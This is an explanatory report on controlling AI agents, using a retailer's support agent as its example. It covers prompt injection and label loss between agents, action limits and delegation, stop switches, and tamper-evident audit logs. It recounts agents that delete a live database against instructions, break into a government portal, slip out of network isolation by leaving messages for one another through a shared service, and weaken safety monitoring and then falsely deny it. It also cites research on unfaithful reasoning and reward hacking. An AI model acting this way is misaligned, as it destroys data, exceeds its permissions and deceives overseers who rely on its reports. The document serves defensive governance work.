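Label tracking also makes agents slower and more expensive to run. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the overhead as substantial enough to limit the technique's use where an agent has to respond quickly. Companies can already use label tracking, however, through FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had been released as part of the company's Agent Framework.

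### Where labels get lost

The protection lasts only as long as the labels stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the labels can disappear when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the retailer's support agent summarizes an email and sends the summary to a payments agent. The support agent treats the text as untrusted, but the payments agent receives it as a request from its user and trusts it. An instruction in the email can then change the payments agent's plan, even though CaMeL protects both agents. The researchers call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with three agents running GPT-5.2.

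Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest models. The small improvement from 0.2% to 0.0% matters because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the researchers did in their own attack.

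Agent memory could create the same gap over time. If the retailer's agent reads an untrusted email on Monday and saves a note about it without the email's label, it will treat the note as trusted on Friday. The label therefore has to be part of the stored note.

Information can also leak through the agent's choice of steps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's secrecy guarantee doesn't cover such leaks. If the agent contacts an outside safety inspector only when a complaint mentions an injury, the inspector learns that someone was hurt even from a blank message. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would essentially ban an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

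Costa and colleagues assume that the model contains nothing secret, which may not hold for a fine-tuned model. If the retailer's model had memorized an address, it could output that address with no label, and the software would treat it as public. This is another reason to keep personal data out of fine-tuning.

### What this rescues of data classification

Much of the retailer's existing classification work is still useful for agents. Training removes the labels from transcripts, but an agent's software can keep them on the passages it retrieves, the summaries it writes and the messages it tries to send. A "restricted" label on an injury call can stop the agent from quoting the call to a courier, even when the agent is working for a lawyer who is allowed to read it. For this to work, the retailer has to check the label when the agent sends data as well as when someone opens the file.

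Ordinary classification ranks data by how much harm its disclosure would do, so it doesn't provide the trust label. A product review on the retailer's website is "public", the least restricted class, because everyone can already read it. But anyone can also write one, so it is among the riskiest things for an agent to read. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes the general point that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone".

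The retailer would therefore have to classify its data a second time, by who could have written it. One label per table would be too coarse, because an order record contains both a price from the retailer's own system and delivery instructions typed by the customer. Costa and colleagues label such fields separately, so the agent can use the price without treating it as suspect.

### People who never agreed

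A secrecy label protects only people whose interests someone thought to record. Suppose a customer connects a personal AI agent to her private email, and her sister writes to her about a medical diagnosis. The customer is allowed to read the unlabeled message, so her agent is too. Her sister chose to tell one person and can't know that a company's software will also process the message.

Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, which oversees many large technology companies for the EU, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026. The statement describes an agent's access to email and direct messages as "on an unprecedented scale". It warns that people who write to the agent's user "are likely to have no knowledge" of the agent or of what it may do with their data.

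Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents and similar tools took from private messages. Ireland's privacy regulator says that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that it has secured clear commitments from the companies not to do it. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge* reports that the commitments apply in Europe and that the regulator did not name the companies. Several companies also made commitments about training on sensitive categories such as health data, and those discussions continue. The commitments matter because the sister could hardly ask a company to remove her message from a model if she didn't know anyone had used it.

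The statement covers only training, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may read the sister's message to answer a question, how long the company may keep it, or who should tell her. The regulator will continue to examine other data protection issues with agents, and in September it already expected more cases involving them, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

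People have long shown their letters to secretaries and relatives without asking the sender, so it would be hard to argue that an agent must always have the sender's consent to read a message. The case for restricting agents is stronger when they keep notes or pass data to other software. Labels could help control what they pass on. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Under that rule, a stranger's instruction couldn't make the customer's agent pass the diagnosis to anyone outside that group, though the company that runs the agent would still process it.

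The retailer has a similar problem with its support mailbox. It can tell customers on its contact page that an agent reads their messages. But a customer whose parcel went next door may include her neighbour's name and phone number, and the neighbour will never see that notice.

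## Permission to act

Labels can keep the support agent from emailing a neighbour's phone number to a stranger, but they don't determine which refunds it should pay. The agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so the retailer has to give it access to the payment system, and an ordinary access rule has no further effect once the agent has connected. Deciding whether the agent may send this customer £45 for this kettle requires action control, the rules that software checks at the moment a system acts.

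### What access to the refund tool leaves open

The details of a refund request, called parameters, might include an order number, an amount and a destination account. A rule that lets the agent use the refund tool would allow both a £45 refund to the card the customer paid with and a £5,000 refund to a stranger's account. Much of the risk lies in the parameters. The retailer can check them and refuse any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a different card.

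Checking each request separately doesn't catch a harmful sequence. If the agent may refund up to £50 without approval, it can issue ten refunds of £45, or £450 in total, and every one passes. The software therefore needs a running total. Darapaneni and colleagues include one in their proposed policy for agents, alongside a limit on the number of steps:

spent so far + this refund ≤ budget for the task

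With a budget of £100, the third £45 refund fails because it would bring the total to £135. The total resets with each new task, so a customer who sends ten separate emails could still collect ten refunds unless the retailer also sets a limit per customer.

Purpose is harder to check than parameters or totals. A £45 refund is proper if the kettle arrived broken, but not if the agent paid it because the customer threatened to post a bad review. The payment system receives the same request in both cases. It can only check for evidence that usually accompanies a proper purpose, such as a record that the customer returned the kettle.

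Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. It places forty bad orders because of an instruction on a vendor's catalogue page. Its identity is valid, its role includes ordering, and it works during business hours, so it breaks no access rule. Their main remedy is to record where each instruction came from and never let the agent take a consequential action on its own because of text it retrieved. That rule would have stopped the first order, while the spending budget in their example would have let the first thirty-nine through. But the rule depends on the agent's software recording the source correctly, and they acknowledge that a successful prompt injection might corrupt that record.

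### Four parts of an agent's authority

Darapaneni and colleagues break down an agent's authority as

authority = data access + inference rights + tool rights + action rights

The plus signs mean that the permissions combine. The examples and the last column below apply the formula to the retailer.

| Part | Example at the retailer | Where software can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Reading a customer's orders | At the database or index |
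| Inference rights | Working out from her orders that she may be pregnant | Hardly anywhere, because it happens inside the model |
| Tool rights | Using the refund tool | At a gateway in front of the tool |
| Action rights | Refunding up to £50 for a returned item | At the same gateway, if it reads the parameters |

Data access and tool rights overlap, because an agent usually reads an order by calling a tool and needs both permissions for that call. Tool rights and action rights are easier to tell apart, because one tool can perform many actions and several tools can have the same effect. For example, the agent could give a customer £45 through the refund tool, as a voucher, or by editing her account balance in the customer database. A limit on the refund tool would miss the other two routes. A limit on giving away money would cover all three, provided someone had identified every tool that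 can give money away.

Inference rights are distinct in principle, since the retailer may want its agent to read an order history to arrange a delivery without inferring that the customer is pregnant. But the model makes that inference without a tool call that software could intercept. Darapaneni and colleagues' policy checks tools and classes of action and leaves data access to ordinary access control, but they describe no equivalent check for inferences. The retailer can instead withhold the data or restrict what the agent does with an inference, but both rely on the other three parts of the formula. The formula is therefore more useful as a checklist for whoever writes the agent's permissions than as a description of four separate controls.

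They also distinguish between predicting, recommending, deciding and executing. A model that scores a loan application differs in legal position and risk from an agent that declines the application and files the refusal. The retailer could use the same model, with the same data access, either to suggest refunds to a clerk or to pay refunds directly.

### Three incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent's credentials allowed it to write to that database. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it. He restored the data, despite the agent's message that this was impossible.

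Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This is ordinary access control, and it would have been enough here, but not for an agent that maintains a live app and has to write to the live database. For that agent, the useful control would be to block deletions until a person approves them in a system the agent can't access.

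In the second incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, describes how the agent made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting interface, without needing an account or password. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent obtained both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

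Anyone was free to use the interface, so the agent had permission to connect. The harm came from what it put in its requests. The portal should have rejected those requests, and its failure to do so is a conventional security flaw. OpenAI might have prevented the harm by checking the content of outgoing requests, or by giving the agent a tool that could only fetch published pages. A list of approved websites would have been less likely to help, because a researcher would reasonably include a government statistics portal on it.

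The third incident began inside OpenAI during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the route. The agents could use an internal service called Artifactory to obtain software components. They wrote files to it to leave messages for other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, then reached the internet through the same service. Allowing the agents only to download components would have prevented the messages, but to keep them off the internet, OpenAI would also have had to close the service's route to it.

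### Accounts made for people and programs

An agent needs an identity to log in with, and the retailer has several kinds to choose from. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) explain in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* why each is a poor fit for an agent. They work for Aurite AI, which builds a control system for agents, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The retailer could let the agent use a manager's account. But organisations create, change and close staff accounts as people join, move and leave, whereas an agent may exist for a single task. A borrowed account also makes the agent's actions look like the manager's in every log. The retailer could instead give the agent a service identity, which organisations use for programs. A service identity can prove which program is calling, but organisations set its permissions on the assumption that someone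 could read the program's code to find out what it will do. That assumption fails for an agent because its model chooses the action and composes the parameters while it runs.

A gateway, which sits between the agent and other software, usually allows or blocks a whole route, such as the connection to the payment system. It would allow a £5,000 refund as well as a £45 one unless someone configured it to check the contents of each request. Many developers instead write checks into the agent's own program. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest arrangement, because the same team can change the agent and its checks in one update, and a fault in the program can disable both.

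The first of five proposed functions, discovery, finds agents and actions that nobody has registered. If the retailer's agent tries to award loyalty points and no rule covers this, the software refuses and adds the action to a table for a manager to review. The table has one row per type of action because an agent may retry endlessly where a person would give up, and a row for every attempt could fill it. The software records the names of the parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

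Identity, the second function, gives each agent a credential that expires within minutes. The system issues it after checking facts the agent can't choose, such as where its program is running. The third function, governance, checks each action against policy before it happens. The fourth, attestation, produces a record that an outsider can verify. The fifth, supply chain, tracks what the agent is made of, including the model and the written descriptions of its tools. Rewording the refund tool's description could change when the agent uses it, even if the code stays the same.

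Oswal and Cadeddu have built most of this and run it in a few private pilots, but the supply-chain checks don't yet affect whether an action goes ahead. They admit that one component, meant to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready". They report no measured outcomes, so their case rests on reasoning about design. It is strongest where it explains what the usual accounts lack.

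The system also has drawbacks. Each agent needs a companion program to handle its credentials, which the paper calls the biggest obstacle to adoption. A governed agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although most of it is reusable. The paper accepts that checks inside the agent's own program are enough if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with no outside parties and will never need a record that proves to others what it did. The retailer's agent might meet the first condition, but it deals with customers, and the retailer may need to prove what the agent did if one of them disputes a refund.

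### Passing authority on

A credential shows which agent is calling, but not whose work it is doing. Darapaneni and colleagues propose replacing an agent's standing permissions with a delegation, a digital token that names the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted tools and actions, the destinations it may send data to, a budget and an expiry time. The OAuth 2.0 token exchange standard already supports acting on another's behalf. If the complaints manager asks the agent to settle one complaint, the token can cover only that complaint for an hour, even though she has permission to settle any of them.

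Agents also pass work to other agents. The retailer's support agent might ask a payments agent to issue the refund. Each handoff should pass on no more authority than the sender has:

rights(payments agent) ⊆ rights(support agent) ⊆ rights(manager)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Without this rule, a support agent that can't issue refunds could get one by asking a payments agent that can, much as Tymshare's customer used the compiler to write to a file he couldn't open himself.

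The rule works for lists of tools but not for money. If the support agent has a £100 budget and gives five other agents £100 each, none of them has more than it had, yet together they can spend £500. The support agent has to divide its budget among them:

b₁ + b₂ + … + b₅ ≤ £100

Here b₁ to b₅ are the amounts it passes on. Darapaneni and colleagues' code enforces the handoff rule by comparing only the lists of tools, so the retailer would need to add a shared total.

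If a customer's personal agent asks a retailer's agent for a refund, the retailer needs proof that the customer authorised the request. Darapaneni and colleagues note that policy software still has no standard way to verify the authority of another organisation's agent.

### Asking a person first

Access systems normally allow or deny a request. Darapaneni and colleagues add a third outcome, review, in which the software holds the action until a person decides. Review is mainly for actions that nobody can undo. A saved draft reply does no harm, but a payment or a deletion takes effect at once.

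They ran their policy on 84 invented cases, which combined seven kinds of action, six amounts of money and two sources of instruction. They report that it allowed 7, sent 42 to a person and denied 35. The 7 doesn't match their description of the policy, which allows all reads and drafts requested by a trusted source and so should have allowed at least 12 cases. With either number, the policy lets the agent do little alone, but the proportions don't predict anyone's workload, because most of an agent's calls may be routine reads.

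The strictest part of the policy blocks legitimate refunds, as trust labels do. If an instruction comes from retrieved text, such as a customer's email, the policy denies every irreversible action and requires review even for reading data. So the agent could never pay a refund, unless a manager's general instruction to handle complaints counts as the source of the instruction.

Reviews take time. If the agent proposes 600 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, the reviews take 20 hours, which is the full working day of two and a half people. The retailer can estimate which refunds are worth checking. A review pays for itself when

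p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the refund is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss from a wrong refund and c the cost of the review. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch half of those, and two minutes of their time costs 80p. Reviews are then worthwhile for refunds above £80. If tired reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, the threshold rises to £400.

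These figures are made up, but the formula shows why adding approvals can backfire. More reviews per person probably lower d, and Darapaneni and colleagues describe a queue that people approve by reflex as a formality. The formula also treats errors as random. Someone who learned that the retailer checks only refunds above £80 would ask for £75, so the retailer still needs to keep a running total of low-value refunds.

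Software can reduce the number of actions people review by choosing which ones they see. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent Codex to turn on Auto-Review, which refers an action back to the user if it judges that the action looks risky. But people never see the actions that the software wrongly judges safe.

The retailer can also make some actions reversible so that fewer need approval. It could hold each refund for an hour before the money leaves, or hide a deleted record for a week before erasing it. The delay gives staff time to correct mistakes. It would be less suitable for deletion requests, because it keeps personal data for longer.

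### Stopping halfway

A company also needs a way to stop an agent that is already running. Letting its credential expire may be too slow. Darapaneni and colleagues allow credentials to last up to 15 minutes, and an agent that issued a refund every two seconds could issue 450 refunds in that time. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a stop switch before every action, so once the switch is on, the agent's next request fails. If the checking system breaks down, it also blocks every action. This is the safer default, but one fault can then stop every agent in the company.

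OpenAI has built a larger version for its own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that tracks research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A program running an agent has to keep requesting output from the model. After a stop order, the servers refuse the job's next request, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains. The delay occurs because the servers keep a temporary copy of each job's permission. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their programs, and output also stops if the central system fails.

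The 35 seconds start when someone, or the monitoring software, decides to stop the job. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training used a misconfigured internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference. A switch would not have helped in the Medicare case, because OpenAI didn't discover the breach until mid-August.

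Halting has no real counterpart for data. If the retailer withdraws a clerk's permission to read a complaint, the complaint stays as it was. Stopping an agent can leave the outside world in a state that nobody intended. Suppose a refund takes three steps:

1. Cancel the order in the customer database.
2. Send the money.
3. Email the customer.

If the agent stops after the first step, the customer has neither a kettle nor her money. If it stops after the second, she has been refunded but hasn't been told, so she may write again and another agent may refund her again. Withdrawing the agent's permissions leaves the refund where it stopped and prevents the agent from completing or reversing it.

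Databases have a partial solution called a transaction, which groups several changes and cancels them all if the program stops before the end. A transaction can restore the cancelled order, but it can't reverse a refund the bank has already made or recall an email that has already gone. To limit the damage, the retailer can give each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same number, and keep a list of unfinished tasks for a clerk to complete. It can also let an agent finish its current step before stopping, if that is less harmful than leaving the step half done. Finishing is usually less harmful for a refund, but staff should immediately stop an agent that is deleting a database.

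The order also has to reach every agent involved. If the support agent has already asked a payments agent to send the money, stopping the support agent does not stop the payment. Delegation tokens help because they identify the task, so the retailer can cancel every token issued for it.

### What banks already do

Banks authorised payments long before anyone ran AI agents. They set transaction limits, require two people to approve large transfers and hold suspicious payments. Operating systems check a program's permissions each time it tries to open or delete a file. One could therefore object that action control is an old practice under a new name and that the retailer already has the tools.

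Much of that is true. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the components of their design as standard and claim novelty only for applying the policy to actions. Agents are also not the first authorised users to follow a false instruction. Darapaneni and colleagues recount a 2024 case in which an employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million after a video call with a fake finance chief and several fake colleagues. They recommend confirmation through a known phone number and approval by more than one person for large transfers. Neither remedy requires anyone to recognise the fake, and both would work equally well if an agent had proposed the transfer.

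The retailer should therefore keep its refund limits in the payment system, where they apply to clerks and agents alike. This works because a payment is a well-defined action with a few checkable parameters. It works much less well for general-purpose tools such as a web browser or a database command line. A single permission covers an almost unlimited range of actions, and nobody can set a sensible limit for each in advance. The Medicare breach happened through a tool of this kind.

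Banks' controls also rely on most staff not trying to abuse them. An agent doesn't face dismissal for issuing ten improper refunds, as a clerk might. The retailer may also run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, so wording that tricks it in one will probably work in many others, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool her colleagues. Limits for agents therefore need to cap the total across all conversations as well as each payment.

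The retailer can make the older controls fit better by giving its agent narrower tools. Instead of write access to the customer database, the agent could have one tool that changes an address, another that adds a note and a third that marks an item as returned. Each tool would have parameters to check, and none could delete a table. The agent would then be unable to fix problems nobody had foreseen, which is a modest loss for customer support but would be a serious one for a coding agent like Replit's, which is useful largely because it can write whatever commands a project needs. Companies that use such an agent have to rely more on separate test databases, approval for deletions and backups that the agent can't alter.

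## Audit logs: what a record of an agent's activity can prove

Limits and approvals won't stop every mistake, so the retailer also needs a way to work out afterwards what its agent did. Suppose a manager discovers that the agent refunded £45 for a kettle that the customer never sent back. The retailer's systems already keep access logs, which prove which account read or changed a record, and when. If a clerk had paid the refund, the manager could identify her from the log and ask her to explain it. An agent can produce an explanation too, but it is much weaker evidence than a clerk's, so the record of the agent's activity has to contain more.

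### One refund, two records

An access log of the refund might have three entries. These entries and the fuller record below are invented.

| Time | Account | Operation | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | support-agent | Read | Email 5512 |
| 10:02:13 | support-agent | Read | Order 7731 |
| 10:02:19 | support-agent | Create | Refund 904 |

The account had permission for all three steps, and a proper refund would leave the same entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions an auditor must answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The access log only partly answers the first, because it omits the amount. In the paper's terms, the log covers the action but doesn't make it recoverable, because nobody could reconstruct the refund from it.

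Someone investigating an agent also needs to know on whose behalf it acted, what it had read, which model version ran, what it changed and whether a person approved the action. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that follows an action through eight stages, from the source data to what the system does with the result. The record for the refund might look like this.

| Stage | What the record contains |
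|---|---|
| Source data | Email 5512, written by the customer; order 7731, one kettle, £45 |
| Retrieval | Returns policy, version 12: no refund without a return unless a manager approves |
| Model | Support model 4.2, standing instructions version 18 |
| Recommendation | Refund £45. Stated reason: "manager has approved". Only email 5512 mentions an approval |
| Decision | The agent decided alone; the approval system has no entry |
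| Action | Refund tool, £45 to the original card, on behalf of the complaints manager |
| Effect | Payment sent; order marked as refunded |
| Feedback | The agent saved a note: "Managers approve kettle refunds without a return" |

The fuller record shows that no manager had given approval and that the claim of approval came from the customer's own email. It also shows that the agent saved this claim as a general rule. The manager should delete the saved rule first, because the agent may otherwise refund other customers who keep their kettles. With only the access log, she might have concluded that the refund tool was faulty.

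A useful record also includes failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or was trying to get around the rule. Darapaneni and colleagues show a log entry from an example in which one agent asked another to pay a refund, although the first had no right to make payments. The software did not pass on that right, and recorded that the instruction came from retrieved text. The researchers regard a request for a right the agents never held as a sign that an outsider planted the instruction.

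A single missing field can make a question unanswerable, however long the log is. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore recommends specifying the policy, the period, the necessary records and who or what writes them before examining the evidence. Take the claim that a manager approved every March refund made without a return. One refund that clearly broke the rule disproves the claim, but confirming it requires evidence that the records captured every such refund and that each one complied. If the retailer has lost an hour of the approval log, it may be impossible to tell whether the refunds from that hour complied, and reporting them as violations would be wrong.

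### Whose action it was

If an agent uses a manager's account, an investigator can't tell which of them acted. Giving the agent a separate identity solves this only if nobody else can use it. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, logs four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's own log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Nobody could tell which, because the gateway recorded the account that sent the email but not the program.

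Approvals can be just as hard to attribute. In the same example, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of an email, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. The agent's own interface wrote the log entry, so the entry proved only that the interface had registered a confirmation under her account. Zhao's example policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission beforehand on a separate server, and the permission must name the recipient and the exact attachment. A permission for a refund could name the order, the amount and the card.

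Even a genuine approval may have been a single click, so Akhtar and Freeman want the record to include the evidence behind the agent's proposal, the scores before and after review, and every change the reviewer made. That would help the retailer notice a reviewer who has accepted hundreds of proposals without changing anything. A lack of changes is weaker evidence about one approval, because a careful reviewer may also find nothing to change.

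### Stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log this reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These logs can save an investigator a lot of time, but the reasoning is itself model output and may leave out what led to the answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the real influences on the answer.

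*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a scoring flaw gave wrong answers full marks. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

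Later work is more encouraging about harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model has more trouble hiding its reasoning if it can't complete the task without writing out the steps. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning generally caught misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. Logged reasoning is therefore worth having, but if it doesn't mention a possible cause of the model's behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the cause played no part.

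A refund decision is simple enough that a model might make it without writing out the real reason, so the retailer should treat "manager has approved" as a possible explanation and test it. It can run the same case twenty times on test copies of its systems, ten with the customer's sentence about the manager and ten without. If the agent pays only when the sentence is there, the sentence influenced it, whatever reason is in the log. The test requires the same model version, instructions and inputs, which is another reason to record them. The retailer can no longer run the test once a supplier withdraws that version.

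Readers of an agent's log can diagnose a fault correctly and still misjudge what the log proves. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to read logs of coding agents and quote their evidence, while software labelled who had written each quoted passage. The models correctly identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words.

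### Who writes the record

The harness, the software that passes a model's tool calls to other programs, usually also writes the log. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A record can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but it logged neither the original reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet they all looked complete.

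An agent with enough access may also interfere with the systems that monitor it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied doing so.

A common protection for logs is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and practically any change to the text produces a different code. Each entry in the log gets a code that also depends on the previous entry's code:

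codeₙ = H(K, n, entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, n is the entry's position in the log and K is a secret key. If someone changes the amount in the third entry, its code no longer matches, and they can't compute a valid one without the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain of this kind on logs with ten entries. The check detected all 500 attempts to alter, delete or reorder entries or to forge codes.

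Those deletions removed an entry from the middle of the log. If someone cuts off the last few entries instead, the rest still forms a valid chain, so another party should regularly receive a copy of the latest code. Whoever holds the key can also rewrite the whole log and compute new codes. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both their system's database and its signing keys could do this. A customer with an earlier export could prove that the log had changed but couldn't prevent the change.

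A hash chain protects a log entry only after the software has written it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's log, then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Zhao proves that no seal on the agent's own log can show that the log is complete. Suppose the agent pays two approved refunds and logs both. Now suppose it also pays an unapproved refund and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical and both have valid codes, so examining the log alone can't confirm that every refund had approval. The proof assumes that the agent or its operators can leave things out, which is realistic given how easily SWE-agent lost tool calls by accident.

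The retailer therefore needs a second record that the agent and its harness can't alter. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with every program started and file changed, and compared this outside record with the harness's log. Anything found only in the outside record had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log had been invented or changed. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences. A company adopting this method should expect to spend time on such exceptions.

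A record of the traffic between programs can also contain false information. When the researchers made a harness report to the model that a failed software test had passed, the false result appeared in the traffic record too. The separate record of programs revealed the false report in all 11 cases by showing that the test had failed.

The retailer already has outside records of this sort. Its payment provider records each refund and its email server records each message, and the agent can edit neither. If the retailer compares these records with the agent's log every night, it will find refunds missing from the log and logged refunds that never took place, though not the reasons for them.

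Better records slow an agent slightly. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But in a busy system, requests can queue while each entry waits for its signature. Oswal and Cadeddu describe storing the entry at once and signing it slightly later. This is faster, but someone could alter the entry before it is signed.

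### Reading 50,000 calls a day

A complete log doesn't help if nobody understands the important entries in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only in a July audit. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 existing transcripts of its own tests for unauthorised access, which it hadn't looked for before. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained such access to real organisations' systems.

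Suppose the retailer's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If five of the day's calls are harmful and she picks calls at random, her chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 240/50,000)⁵ ≈ 2.4%

To raise that to 95%, the retailer would have to check about 22,500 calls a day, which would take 94 reviewers. If five harmful calls occur every day, one reviewer has about an even chance of seeing at least one within a month. Random checks can therefore reveal a persistent fault but will usually miss one that lasts a single day. The calculation also assumes the reviewer recognises a harmful call when she sees it.

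A language model can read every call, but it makes mistakes too. Dai and colleagues tested how well models and people noticed a single careful alteration to a log. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

Nobody has shown that these error rates apply to harmful tool calls, but they can illustrate how errors affect a reviewer's work. The table shows the results if a model screens all 50,000 calls at these rates and the reviewer then checks 240 randomly chosen flagged calls.

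| How the retailer chooses calls for review | Calls flagged per day | Chance that the reviewer sees a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 2.4% |
| Flags with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates | About 21,000 | 4.8% |
| Flags with Claude Sonnet 5's error rates | About 2,500 | 21% |

The model that misses more harmful calls is more useful here because it raises far fewer false alarms. Even so, the reviewer would see none of the harmful calls on about four days out of five.

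Software can check some rules on every call without this kind of error. It can confirm that a refund has a matching approval and that the payment provider recorded the same amount. The reviewer can then spend her time on judgments that can't be reduced to fixed rules, such as whether a complaint justified a refund.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs. High-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring once a system is in use.

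Article 19 requires providers, which develop such systems or have them developed, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. activemind.legal's *Article 19* includes the qualification that other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, may provide otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty, with the same qualification, on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

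None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I.

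Annex III includes certain uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that answers complaints and pays refunds probably falls outside it, so the retailer would keep records of the agent's actions for its own reasons rather than to meet the logging duties. If the retailer used an agent to screen job applicants, those duties would probably apply.

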